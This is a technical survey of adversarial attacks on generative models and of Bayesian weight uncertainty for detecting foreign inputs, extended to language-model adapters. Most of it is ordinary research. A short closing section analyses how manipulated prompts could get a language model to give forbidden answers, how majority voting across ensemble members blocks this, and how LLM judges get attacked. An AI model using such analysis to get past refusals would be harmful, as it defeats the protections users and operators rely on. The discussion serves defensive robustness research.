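Arce and colleagues tested their framework on MNIST with perturbations of length 2. All the networks in the table are mean-field Bayesian networks, and the figures are percentage accuracy.

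| Training | Clean | One-step PGD | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96 | 32 | 6 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 81 | 67 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Learned attacker | 96 | 81 | 60 |

Since every network compared has a posterior over its weights, these gains come from randomising the attack. The adversarial training baseline also used only one-step attacks. Adding noise to those attacks raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 14% to 67%, so the noise may mainly have repaired a weakness of one-step training. A baseline trained on many-step PGD would have been a harder test.

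Averaging also gives no worst-case guarantee. If nine equally likely perturbations leave the correct class at 99% and a tenth lowers it to 1%, the average likelihood is still 89%. In practice, Arce and colleagues average the log-likelihoods, which is easier to optimise and penalises the bad case more. In this example, that average is equivalent to a likelihood of 63%.

The framework also includes a defence that leaves training unchanged. The system estimates which clean inputs could have led to the one it receives and averages the predictions for those. The better of two versions kept 81% accuracy under 50-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 89%. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction.

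### What a certificate for a density would need

None of these papers applies its method to a generative model. Pope and colleagues have trained flows adversarially, but with a single weight setting. The closest model for a density certificate comes from Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*. For a linear prediction $\theta^\top x$ with Gaussian noise, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ is known exactly, and the attacked loss is

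$$\frac{\big(|y - \theta^\top x| + \epsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}$$

The attack raises the first term from 0.125 to 0.245 when the error is 0.5, the weight vector has length 2, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. Sabanayagam and colleagues use this loss to define a Gibbs posterior, then derive upper bounds on the posterior's expected loss on new, attacked data.

The same kind of guarantee for a density model would limit the average of $-\log p(x')$ when an attacker perturbs normal data. It would not cover foreign inputs, because the average includes only data like the training set. An anomaly detector needs a guarantee for each input that every permitted perturbation keeps the log-density above the acceptance threshold if the image is normal and below it if the image is foreign.

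Suppose that, throughout this region, member $m$ of a fixed ensemble has a log-density between $l_m$ and $u_m$. The averaged density $\bar{p}$ then satisfies

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{l_m}\Big) \;\le\; \log \bar{p}(x') \;\le\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{u_m}\Big)$$

One member with a high lower bound is therefore almost enough to certify that a normal image passes, but a single loose upper bound prevents us from certifying that a foreign image is rejected.

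For a continuous posterior, the upper bound is also harder to certify when the model outputs a density instead of class probabilities. In a classifier, weight settings outside the boxes can add no more to the averaged probability than their share of the posterior, because no prediction exceeds 1. A density can be arbitrarily large, so settings with even a millionth of the posterior could in principle raise the average above any threshold. A certificate would need a limit on the density itself, for example from a minimum amount of noise in the model.

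The bounds would also have to be much tighter than for a classifier. A flow's log-density includes the logarithm of a determinant, which is often a sum of many scaling terms. An uncertainty of 0.01 in each of 3,072 terms adds up to about 31 nats in either direction. Some of the variation in density is real, as in the linear flow that Pope and colleagues analysed. A guarantee that the density hardly changes would therefore be false for an accurate model, even if its decision to accept or reject an input were stable.

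## Attacks on generative models and detection by weight uncertainty

An attacker can greatly change the likelihood that an ordinary normalizing flow assigns to an image, and can make a variational autoencoder badly misrepresent one. Even without an attacker, density models often assign higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data than to images similar to it. Averaging likelihoods over several networks does little to fix this. Measuring how much the networks disagree works much better, but almost all of the tests used images that nobody had altered to fool the detector.

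### Attacks on flows

For a linear flow, Pope and colleagues derived the perturbation of a given length that lowers the likelihood most, starting from any point and not only from the mean. Let $c_i$ be the point's distance from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction of the data, and $\lambda_i$ the variance along that direction. The perturbation along it is

$$\delta_i = \frac{c_i}{2\eta\lambda_i - 1}$$

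where the constant $\eta$ sets the total length. The perturbation pushes the point away from the mean in every direction, but magnifies its distance most where the variance is smallest. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the point lies one standard deviation out in both directions, at $(1, 0.1)$. The best perturbation of length 0.1 moves it by 0.005 along the wide direction and by 0.1 along the narrow one, which lowers the log-density by 1.5 nats. A step of the same length along the wide direction alone would lower it by only 0.1.

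Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity but worsens the fit to unattacked data. If the variance is the same in all directions, one round of training on attacked data keeps the mean and widens the Gaussian. In ten dimensions, with unit variance and perturbations of length 1, the attack lowers the average log-density by 3.6 nats before that round and by 2.1 nats after it. The widening also lowers the average log-density of unattacked data by 0.6 nats. Training fails against a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker adds to every input, because the flow shifts its mean by that change and the attacker can add the same change again.

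Pope and colleagues then attacked Glow with 32 steps of PGD, lowering the log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 test images. They compared a model trained on ordinary images, one trained on attacked images, and a hybrid trained on equal numbers of both. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, with perturbation limits on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
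|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

The figure of two million mostly shows that the model broke, because the likelihood calculation became unstable at limits of 8 and above. Results were less extreme on bedroom photographs, where a limit of 8 raised the ordinary model's score from 2.4 to 27 and the hybrid model's from 2.9 to 5.6.

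Hybrid training kept most of the accuracy on ordinary images, but purely adversarial training did not. A flow trained only on attacked images learns to generate attacked images, and Pope and colleagues found that its samples had low likelihood under the ordinary model.

The hybrid model is still quite sensitive to attacks. An attack with a limit of 1 raised its score by 1.1 bits per dimension, or about 2,300 nats per image. A longer attack might have done more damage. When Pope and colleagues attacked RealNVP, another flow, on pictures of faces, the score rose from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 steps and to 24.9 after 50, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8. The published averages cover only attacks that lower the likelihood of normal images, so they don't show whether hybrid training makes it harder to pass off a foreign image as normal.

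### Attacks on inference networks and autoencoders

An attacker can also target the flows used in simulation-based inference by changing the observation $x$ from which the flows infer the simulator's parameters $\varphi$. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, found that barely noticeable changes could drastically alter the inferred distribution in benchmark problems and a real example from neuroscience. Simulations run with the resulting parameters looked highly unrealistic.

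Their defence penalises the flow's Fisher information, which measures how quickly the output distribution $q$ changes with the observation. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\varphi \mid x)\,\|\,q(\varphi \mid x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose $q$ is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean moves by 5 for every unit change in $x$. Changing $x$ by 0.04 then moves the mean by two standard deviations, and the divergence is 2 nats. Training can lower $F$ by making the mean respond less to the observation or by widening the distribution, and both can make the answer less informative. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes regularisation of this kind as giving up some accuracy for robustness.

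This penalty does not require a posterior over the weights. The Bayesian flows that Delaunoy and colleagues built for the same task also give wider distributions, but the tests measured coverage on ordinary simulations, so the results don't show how these flows behave under attack.

The encoder of a VAE is easy to attack. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, looked for small changes to an image that move its latent distribution $q(z \mid x)$ as far as possible. The decoder then reconstructs a different picture, and any classifier that uses the latent vector is likely to give the wrong label.

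Their defence runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the latent vector $z$, with all the weights fixed. It starts from the encoder's output for the attacked image and moves towards latent vectors that are probable under $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$. The rationale is that a very small change to an image should hardly change the true distribution of $z$ given the image, so a large change in the encoder's output must come from its approximation, which sampling can correct. The proof covers only very small perturbations.

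The table shows results for attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is that of a simple classifier applied to the latent vectors. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, and 1 means identical. Kuzina and colleagues measured accuracy under an attack on the classifier and similarity under a separate attack on the encoder.

| Images | Sampling of $z$ | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Similarity, attacked |
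|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 90 | 8 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | yes | 76 | 25 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 78 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 56 | 14 | 0.66 |
| Coloured digits | no | 100 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Coloured digits | yes | 42 | 16 | 0.96 |

Sampling repaired the reconstructions much better than the predicted labels. On unattacked images, the defence reduced reconstruction error but also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 58 percentage points for the coloured digits, although Kuzina and colleagues present it as harmless to such images. Accuracy probably fell because the classifier had been trained on the encoder's own latent vectors and was now given slightly different ones.

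In most of these tests, the attacker did not know about the defence. When Kuzina and colleagues let the attack take the sampling into account, damaging perturbations were much harder to find. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack may have failed only because a long random simulation is hard to differentiate through. They suggest stronger adaptive attacks as future work. The decoder keeps a single weight setting throughout, so the tests also don't show whether averaging over weights would help.

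### Generative classifiers

A density model can also serve as a classifier by learning a density $p(x \mid y)$ for each class $y$ and using Bayes' rule to turn these densities into class probabilities. In 2018, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reported that such generative classifiers withstood attacks better than Bayesian neural networks. But Fetaya, Jacobsen and Zemel found in a 2019 paper, cited by Pope and colleagues, that even nearly optimal conditional generative models were vulnerable when used as classifiers.

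The sizes of the likelihoods suggest why. If an image has a log-density of −3,000 under the right class and −3,010 under a wrong one, the classifier gives the right class a probability of 99.995%. To change the label, the attacker needs only to shift the difference by 10 nats, which is 0.005 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. The two densities probably respond similarly to a perturbation, so their difference moves less than either one. Still, the weakest attack moved even the hybrid flow's likelihood by more than 200 times the shift needed to change the label.

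### High likelihoods for foreign images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that rejecting low-likelihood images, the obvious way to detect foreign ones, can fail completely even without an attack. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, so the model assigned the foreign images a higher log-likelihood, by about 2,300 nats per image on average. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits per dimension, than to Fashion-MNIST test images, at 2.96. VAEs and PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, had the same problem.

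Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to foreign data than to its training data. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in each dimension, and the foreign data have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The foreign data lie closer to the peak, so their average log-density under the true model is higher by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.25) = 0.375$ nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions.

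Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to deep flows with a second-order approximation. If foreign data $q$ and training data $p^*$ have the same mean $x_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big)$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the two covariance matrices. The curvature at a peak is negative, so data with less variance get a higher average likelihood. The average pixel values of the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 images are similar, but the house numbers have between 11% and 21% less variance in each colour channel.

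For flows whose volume factor is the same for every input, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers with practically any weights. Every network in a posterior over such flows would then share the fault, so averaging could not remove it. The argument does not cover the standard version of Glow, whose volume factor varies with the input, so networks drawn from a posterior over its weights could still disagree.

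Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different random starts and averaged their likelihoods, but the house numbers still had the higher likelihood by almost the same margin. The log of the average of five likelihoods is within 1.6 nats of the highest model's log-likelihood, so averaging could have helped with a gap of 2,300 nats only if every model had given the house numbers a low likelihood.

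Overfitting doesn't explain the fault either, because the gap was present throughout training and early stopping would not have prevented it. The fault also gives an attacker a method that needs no gradients or access to the network. Fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

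### Detection with an ensemble

Choi and colleagues also trained five models separately, but scored images with the WAIC, which penalises disagreement between the models. The table compares the WAIC with the likelihood from a single network, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a detector rates a random foreign image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the detector tends to rate the foreign images as less suspicious.

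| Model and training images | Images to detect | Single likelihood (%) | WAIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 7.5 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Faces | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 42.3 | 76.6 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | Attacked inputs | 0.1 | 100 |
| VAE, MNIST | Attacked inputs | 0 | 100 |

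The result for house numbers is the reverse of what Nalisnick and colleagues found with the same architecture and the same number of networks. The main difference between the studies is the score they used. Choi and colleagues did not report the averaged likelihood, but the two studies together suggest that ensembles help because their members disagree, not because their likelihoods are averaged. The Glow models disagreed much more about how far the house numbers should lie from the centre of the latent space than they did about the CIFAR-10 images.

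The WAIC did not help detect upside-down photographs, which share most of their pixel statistics with the originals. It improved the detection of fraudulent credit-card transactions only from 94.6% to 94.7%. The study trained all five networks in the ordinary way, so it does not compare a plain ensemble with samples from a posterior.

The last two rows of the table come closest to a direct test of weight uncertainty against attacks on a generative model. Choi and colleagues used FGSM to raise the VAE's estimated likelihood for meaningless inputs. The single network assigned practically every attacked input a higher likelihood than the real images, but the WAIC still identified all the attacked inputs.

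This is weaker evidence for ensembles than it looks, because the attack was easy to detect without one. The KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior over latent vectors, which is one term in a single VAE's training objective, also identified every attacked input. The attack had mostly improved the other term, which measures reconstruction error, and left the KL divergence abnormally high. The attack also targeted the likelihood, not the WAIC, and the paper reports no attack on the Glow ensemble.

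### Detection with Bayesian autoencoders

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato replaced the ensemble with a posterior over the weights of a VAE. They sampled with stochastic-gradient HMC, discarded the samples from the first pass through the data and stored one set of weights after each later pass. One version sampled only the decoder and kept a single encoder, while the other sampled both. Their score, $D$, measures how evenly an image's density is spread across the sampled models.

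When trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested with MNIST digits as the foreign images, the version with sampled encoders reached an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 55.7% for the likelihood of an ordinary VAE. When trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10, the figures were 81.4% and 57.4%. A harder test held out two of the ten clothing types from training and treated them as foreign. Sampling only the decoder worked slightly better there than the version with sampled encoders, reaching 69.3%, compared with 56.5% for the likelihood.

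These gains were again obtained with the disagreement score $D$. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato state that the averaged likelihood remains unreliable for foreign inputs, and cite the experiment with five Glow models. They included a plain ensemble of five VAEs, which reached only 54.1% on digits and 29.3% on CIFAR-10. But they scored that ensemble with the WAIC and the Bayesian VAE with $D$, so the difference could come from the score, the posterior or the number of members. Applying $D$ to the plain ensemble would have helped separate these explanations.

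Glazunov and Zarras compared three ways of approximating the posterior over the decoder's weights: mean-field variational inference, stochastic-gradient HMC, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. Each model averaged 200 sampled networks. They also proposed two scores: the entropy of the members' shares of the density, which is closely related to $D$, and the standard deviation of the members' log-likelihoods. The table gives AUROC in percent for the two harder directions, in which the foreign images are simpler than the training images.

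| Score | Digits: mean-field | Digits: HMC | Digits: SWAG | House numbers: mean-field | House numbers: HMC | House numbers: SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood | 40.4 | 40.4 | 25.1 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| WAIC | 59.5 | 55.8 | 19.9 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| $D$ | 96.4 | 95.3 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 73.3 |
| Entropy of shares | 98.0 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Standard deviation | 99.6 | 99.6 | 19.9 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 71.3 |

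The averaged likelihood performed poorly under all three methods, and for digits it was worse than guessing. Scores based only on disagreement among the same sampled networks did far better. The WAIC fell in between because it also contains the mean log-likelihood, which varies so much from image to image that it can outweigh the disagreement.

The networks sampled with SWAG disagreed more about familiar clothing than about foreign digits, so the standard deviation scored only 19.9%. The WAIC had the same score, as one would expect if the variance were large enough to outweigh the mean. With mean-field inference or HMC, the standard deviation was nearly perfect. Whether disagreement is a useful warning therefore depends on how the networks were sampled, and a user without foreign examples would have no easy way to notice the reversal under SWAG.

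SWAG added almost nothing to training time, while mean-field inference took up to five times as long as training an ordinary VAE, and HMC took somewhat less time than mean-field inference. Glazunov and Zarras argue that their methods therefore take less computation than separately training an ensemble of more than five members. But their tables include no plain ensemble, so they don't show whether five separately trained VAEs would have detected foreign images equally well. They also chose their two scores after seeing how the existing ones performed, which may make the results on these datasets look better than they would on new ones.

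Some of the disagreement in both studies may come from sampling noise rather than from differences in the weights. A VAE's likelihood is estimated from latent vectors drawn from the encoder. The encoder is less accurate on foreign images, so the estimates are probably noisier there, and two estimates from the same network could differ noticeably. Repeating the estimate with one fixed network would show how much of the spread is sampling noise. If noise explained most of it, a single VAE could provide the same detection signal without a posterior over weights.

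### The missing direct test

A brief literature search found no attack designed against a Bayesian flow or a Bayesian autoencoder. The search was too narrow to rule one out, because it did not include Bayesian diffusion models or a separate check of work from 2025 and 2026.

Such an attack would be straightforward to write. If $l_m$ is the log-density that member $m$ assigns to the input and $\bar{l}$ is the mean over $M$ members, the gradient of the WAIC is

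$$\nabla_x \mathrm{WAIC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big[1 - 2(l_m - \bar{l})\big]\,\nabla_x l_m$$

In the earlier example, nine members give a foreign image −5,000 nats and one gives it −3,000, so the bracket is 401 for each of the nine and −3,599 for the other. The attack therefore raises the nine low log-densities and lowers the high one until they are roughly equal, and only then concentrates on raising them all together. Against a detector that uses only the standard deviation, the attacker only has to make the log-densities similar, even if they are all extremely low.

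It is unclear how often such attacks would succeed. Attacks on the uncertainty of Bayesian classifiers succeeded against the approximate posteriors that take the least computation, which is a reason for pessimism. But matching ten log-densities to within a few nats may be harder than making ten classifiers choose the same label, because small changes strongly affect each density. A first test could attack a plain ensemble and a sampled posterior of the same size and compare the results. This would need little computing power, since Choi and colleagues trained each of their VAEs for only 5,000 steps on images of 28 by 28 pixels.

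## Bayesian weights in large language models

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is therefore a generative model with an exact likelihood, so overfitting and posterior averaging mean the same thing as they do for a normalizing flow.

Sampling from the posterior predictive means drawing one member and generating the entire text with it. Averaging the members' probabilities separately at each token gives a different distribution. Suppose one member always generates "yes yes" and another always generates "no no". The posterior predictive contains only those two texts, while averaging at each token also produces "yes no" a quarter of the time. Most experiments avoid the issue by using multiple-choice questions, for which the model works as a classifier.

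### Posteriors over small adapters

A posterior over all the weights of a modern language model is intractable, as Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Researchers therefore usually freeze the pre-trained weights and put the posterior on a small set of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model for a new task, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

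$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$, fine-tuning adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Fine-tuning a language model on little data can raise its accuracy and still overfit. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on the small version of WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions about everyday reasoning. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but log loss also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61, because the fine-tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong. Giving both answers a probability of 50% every time would have produced a loss of only 0.69.

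A posterior over adapter weights covers only the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning. All models sampled from it share the same pre-trained weights, along with any text those weights have memorised and any weakness to manipulated prompts.

### Bayesian-LoRA

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both adapter matrices random. A small random matrix $U$, 9 by 9 in the main tests, controls each of them. It starts as Gaussian noise and passes through a normalizing flow, which here describes uncertainty about weights rather than data. Two learned matrices, $T_r$ and $T_c$, then expand $U$ to full size:

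$$A = T_r\,U\,T_c + \lambda\,\Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

The last term is extra Gaussian noise with scale $\lambda$, and $B$ has the same form. Training maximises a variational objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(U)\,\|\,p(U)\big) - \frac{K}{2}\big(\lambda^2 - 1 - 2\ln\lambda\big)$$

$K$ is the number of adapter weights, and the KL term is a sum over all the small matrices. The final penalty is zero at $\lambda = 1$ and grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about 1.8 nats per weight, or 8 million nats for the 4.48 million adapter weights in the main tests. Guessing at random on all 4,957 training questions of OpenBookQA, a four-choice science quiz, would give a total loss of only about 6,900 nats. Under the formula as written, the data therefore have almost no influence on $\lambda$, which would rise to 1 or whatever upper limit the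 researchers set.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling divides a single network's scores by one number tuned on held-out data, and is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior. The Laplace approximation is centred on the trained adapter.

| Questions | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
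|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | Accuracy (%) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| | Calibration error (%) | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| | Log loss | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy (%) | 64.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| | Calibration error (%) | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| | Log loss | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| OpenBookQA | Accuracy (%) | 77.7 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 81.6 |
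| | Calibration error (%) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| | Log loss | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Bayesian-LoRA was the most accurate method on five of the study's six question sets but had the lowest calibration error on only two. On WinoGrande, its log loss of 0.79 was worse than that of a model that always gives both answers equal probability. The baseline's loss of 2.75 is puzzling because Lin and colleagues say they chose each method's stopping point by its log loss on validation data, which should have prevented a loss that high.

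When Lin and colleagues removed the flow and nearly all the randomness in control runs on OpenBookQA, the results matched ordinary LoRA, with 77.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 9.8%. With randomness but no flow, accuracy was 79.0% and calibration error was 5.8%. The full method gave 81.6% and 5.7%. The randomness therefore accounts for nearly all of the better calibration, and the flow for most of the extra accuracy. These runs don't separate the effect of noise during training from the effect of averaging afterwards.

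In a test on Wikipedia text, the log loss per token was 1.75 for ordinary LoRA, 1.71 for one network sampled from the posterior and 1.66 for an average of two. Nearly half of the improvement in this test therefore came without averaging.

Lin and colleagues also took models trained on OpenBookQA and tested them on other subjects. Laplace was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on similar science questions, but less well calibrated on three of four more distant subjects. On law questions, calibration error was 35.2% for ordinary LoRA, 23.9% for Laplace and 16.5% for Bayesian-LoRA. On engineering questions, it was 12.8% for Laplace and 20.4% for Bayesian-LoRA, which was also less accurate than ordinary LoRA. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in C-LoRA, another adapter designed to estimate uncertainty. C-LoRA's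 calibration error was 6.5% on OpenBookQA but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics.

### Comparisons with simpler remedies

Samplawski and colleagues compared several Bayesian adapters with simpler methods. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian adapters at every model size. Larger models were also better calibrated after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was less miscalibration to correct. As the WinoGrande training set grew, the results of all the methods converged. The Bayesian adapters therefore helped mainly when data were scarce, as one would expect if they reduce overfitting.

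The Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. In tests that started with ten labelled examples and added ten per round, every Bayesian adapter except Laplace achieved a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. ScalaBL, which Samplawski and several of the same colleagues had developed, did especially well. Most of the Bayesian methods needed ten passes through the network for each prediction.

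Sampling an adapter's posterior with small batches is difficult because the gradient estimates occasionally contain very large errors. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) address this by taking a kind of median of three gradient estimates and limiting how far a fourth can move the result from it. They tested the sampler on OpenBookQA and on the yes/no questions in SLAKE, a dataset of questions about medical images.

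| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | OpenBookQA log loss | SLAKE accuracy (%) | SLAKE log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 0.62 | 89.2 | 1.07 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 0.29 | 89.2 | 0.28 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6 | 0.46 | 90.0 | 0.66 |
| Laplace | 91.9 | 0.32 | 89.4 | 0.28 |
| Mean-field (BLoB) | 90.8 | 0.30 | 88.9 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary Langevin sampling | 86.7 | 0.37 | 89.9 | 0.29 |
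| Robust Langevin sampling | 92.1 | 0.26 | 90.6 | 0.25 |

The robust sampler was the most accurate method on both sets, but its lead over ordinary LoRA on OpenBookQA was only about three of the 500 test questions. Temperature scaling achieved over 90% of the sampler's reduction in log loss by tuning a single number. The sampler's convergence theorems don't cover the version tested, which adds noise to a standard optimiser instead of using the step sizes from the theory.

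### Sampling one layer of Llama 3

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 (218 million weights) on science textbooks. They ran ten stochastic-gradient HMC chains in parallel and used the final weights of each chain as one member of the ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer include this experiment in their case for sampling.

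The models then predicted the missing last word of 100 scientific statements in English and in Samoan, a language unlike anything in the textbooks. Duffield and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separated the two languages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction, and disagreement is the part that comes from differences between ensemble members.

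| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, disagreement | Log loss, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Samples from one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Detection improved from 0.80 to 0.95. Two-thirds of that gain came from averaging over the ten chains, and the rest from looking only at disagreement. The English loss rose by 0.20, so the correct word typically received about 18% less probability. Some of the rise may be chance, since the single network's loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 between training runs. The individual members were probably also worse than the conventionally trained network. Averaging is unlikely to have caused the rise, because the log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the members' mean loss.

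Samples from one chain disagreed less about Samoan than about English, so their disagreement was misleading. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed in a single mode. Glazunov and Zarras found the same reversal when they sampled autoencoders with SWAG.

The study doesn't include an ordinary deep ensemble of ten networks. Duffield and colleagues point out that with a large dataset the sampler adds very little noise, so a deep ensemble is close to their method. The better detection may therefore come from training ten networks separately rather than from Bayesian sampling. The study also didn't test Samoan text altered to fool the detector.

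### Training whole language models

Mean-field variational inference can also train every weight of a language model. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) does this with IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for each weight. The researchers trained three models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens. They compared IVON with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the log loss per token (lower is better).

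| Weights | Validation perplexity, AdamW | Validation perplexity, IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

These gains are between 0.01 and 0.03 nats per token. The training loss also fell, so IVON apparently fitted the data better rather than overfitting less. The researchers had tuned IVON on a smaller model but took AdamW's settings from earlier work. Averaging over networks sampled from the posterior lowered the loss further, given enough samples.

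In *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025), correcting IVON's gradient estimates further lowered the perplexity of the smallest model, but tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same amount of computation. For adapters, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) reports better accuracy and calibration at about the speed of AdamW. Sampling with the full learned variance improved calibration but lost some accuracy compared with using the mean weights alone.

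The strongest evidence that averaging reduces overfitting in language models comes from ordinary ensembles. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied training with plentiful computing power but scarce text. Enlarging a single well-regularised model lowered its loss towards a limit, and an ensemble of independently trained models had a significantly lower limit. With 200 million tokens, the full recipe, which also included regularisation and repeated passes through the data, needed about a fifth as much data as the baseline. A single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, so most of the gain didn't require running many networks for every prediction.

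Regularising a single network remains important in this setting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that strong weight decay is critical to preventing overfitting when models train repeatedly on limited text.

### Adversarial prompts

There seems to be no published test of a weight posterior against adversarial prompts, although a wider search might find one. The result of such a test would depend heavily on the form of averaging. Suppose a manipulated prompt makes one of ten ensemble members produce a forbidden answer while the other nine refuse. If the system draws one member at random for each answer, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, and an attacker who can try seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote would block the attack unless the same prompt worked on most of the members. Members that differ only in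 a small adapter may well fail on the same prompts.

Some related defences have resisted attacks better than a single ordinary model. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) made the attention inside pre-trained language models random, and standard text attacks failed more often. But the randomness was not a posterior over weights, and the attacks ran with default settings. An attacker who averaged over the randomness might have succeeded more often, as happened with Bayesian image classifiers.

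*Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning* (2024) combined several text classifiers with random smoothing and masking of the input. In one test on film reviews, smoothing and masking alone multiplied the number of queries an attack needed by about five. The full method, including the ensemble, raised that number by only about another quarter.

Language models can also judge other models' answers, which gives people a reason to attack them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports that a majority vote among different models made such attacks less successful. Those judges were separate models, so they probably shared fewer weaknesses than members of an adapter posterior would.

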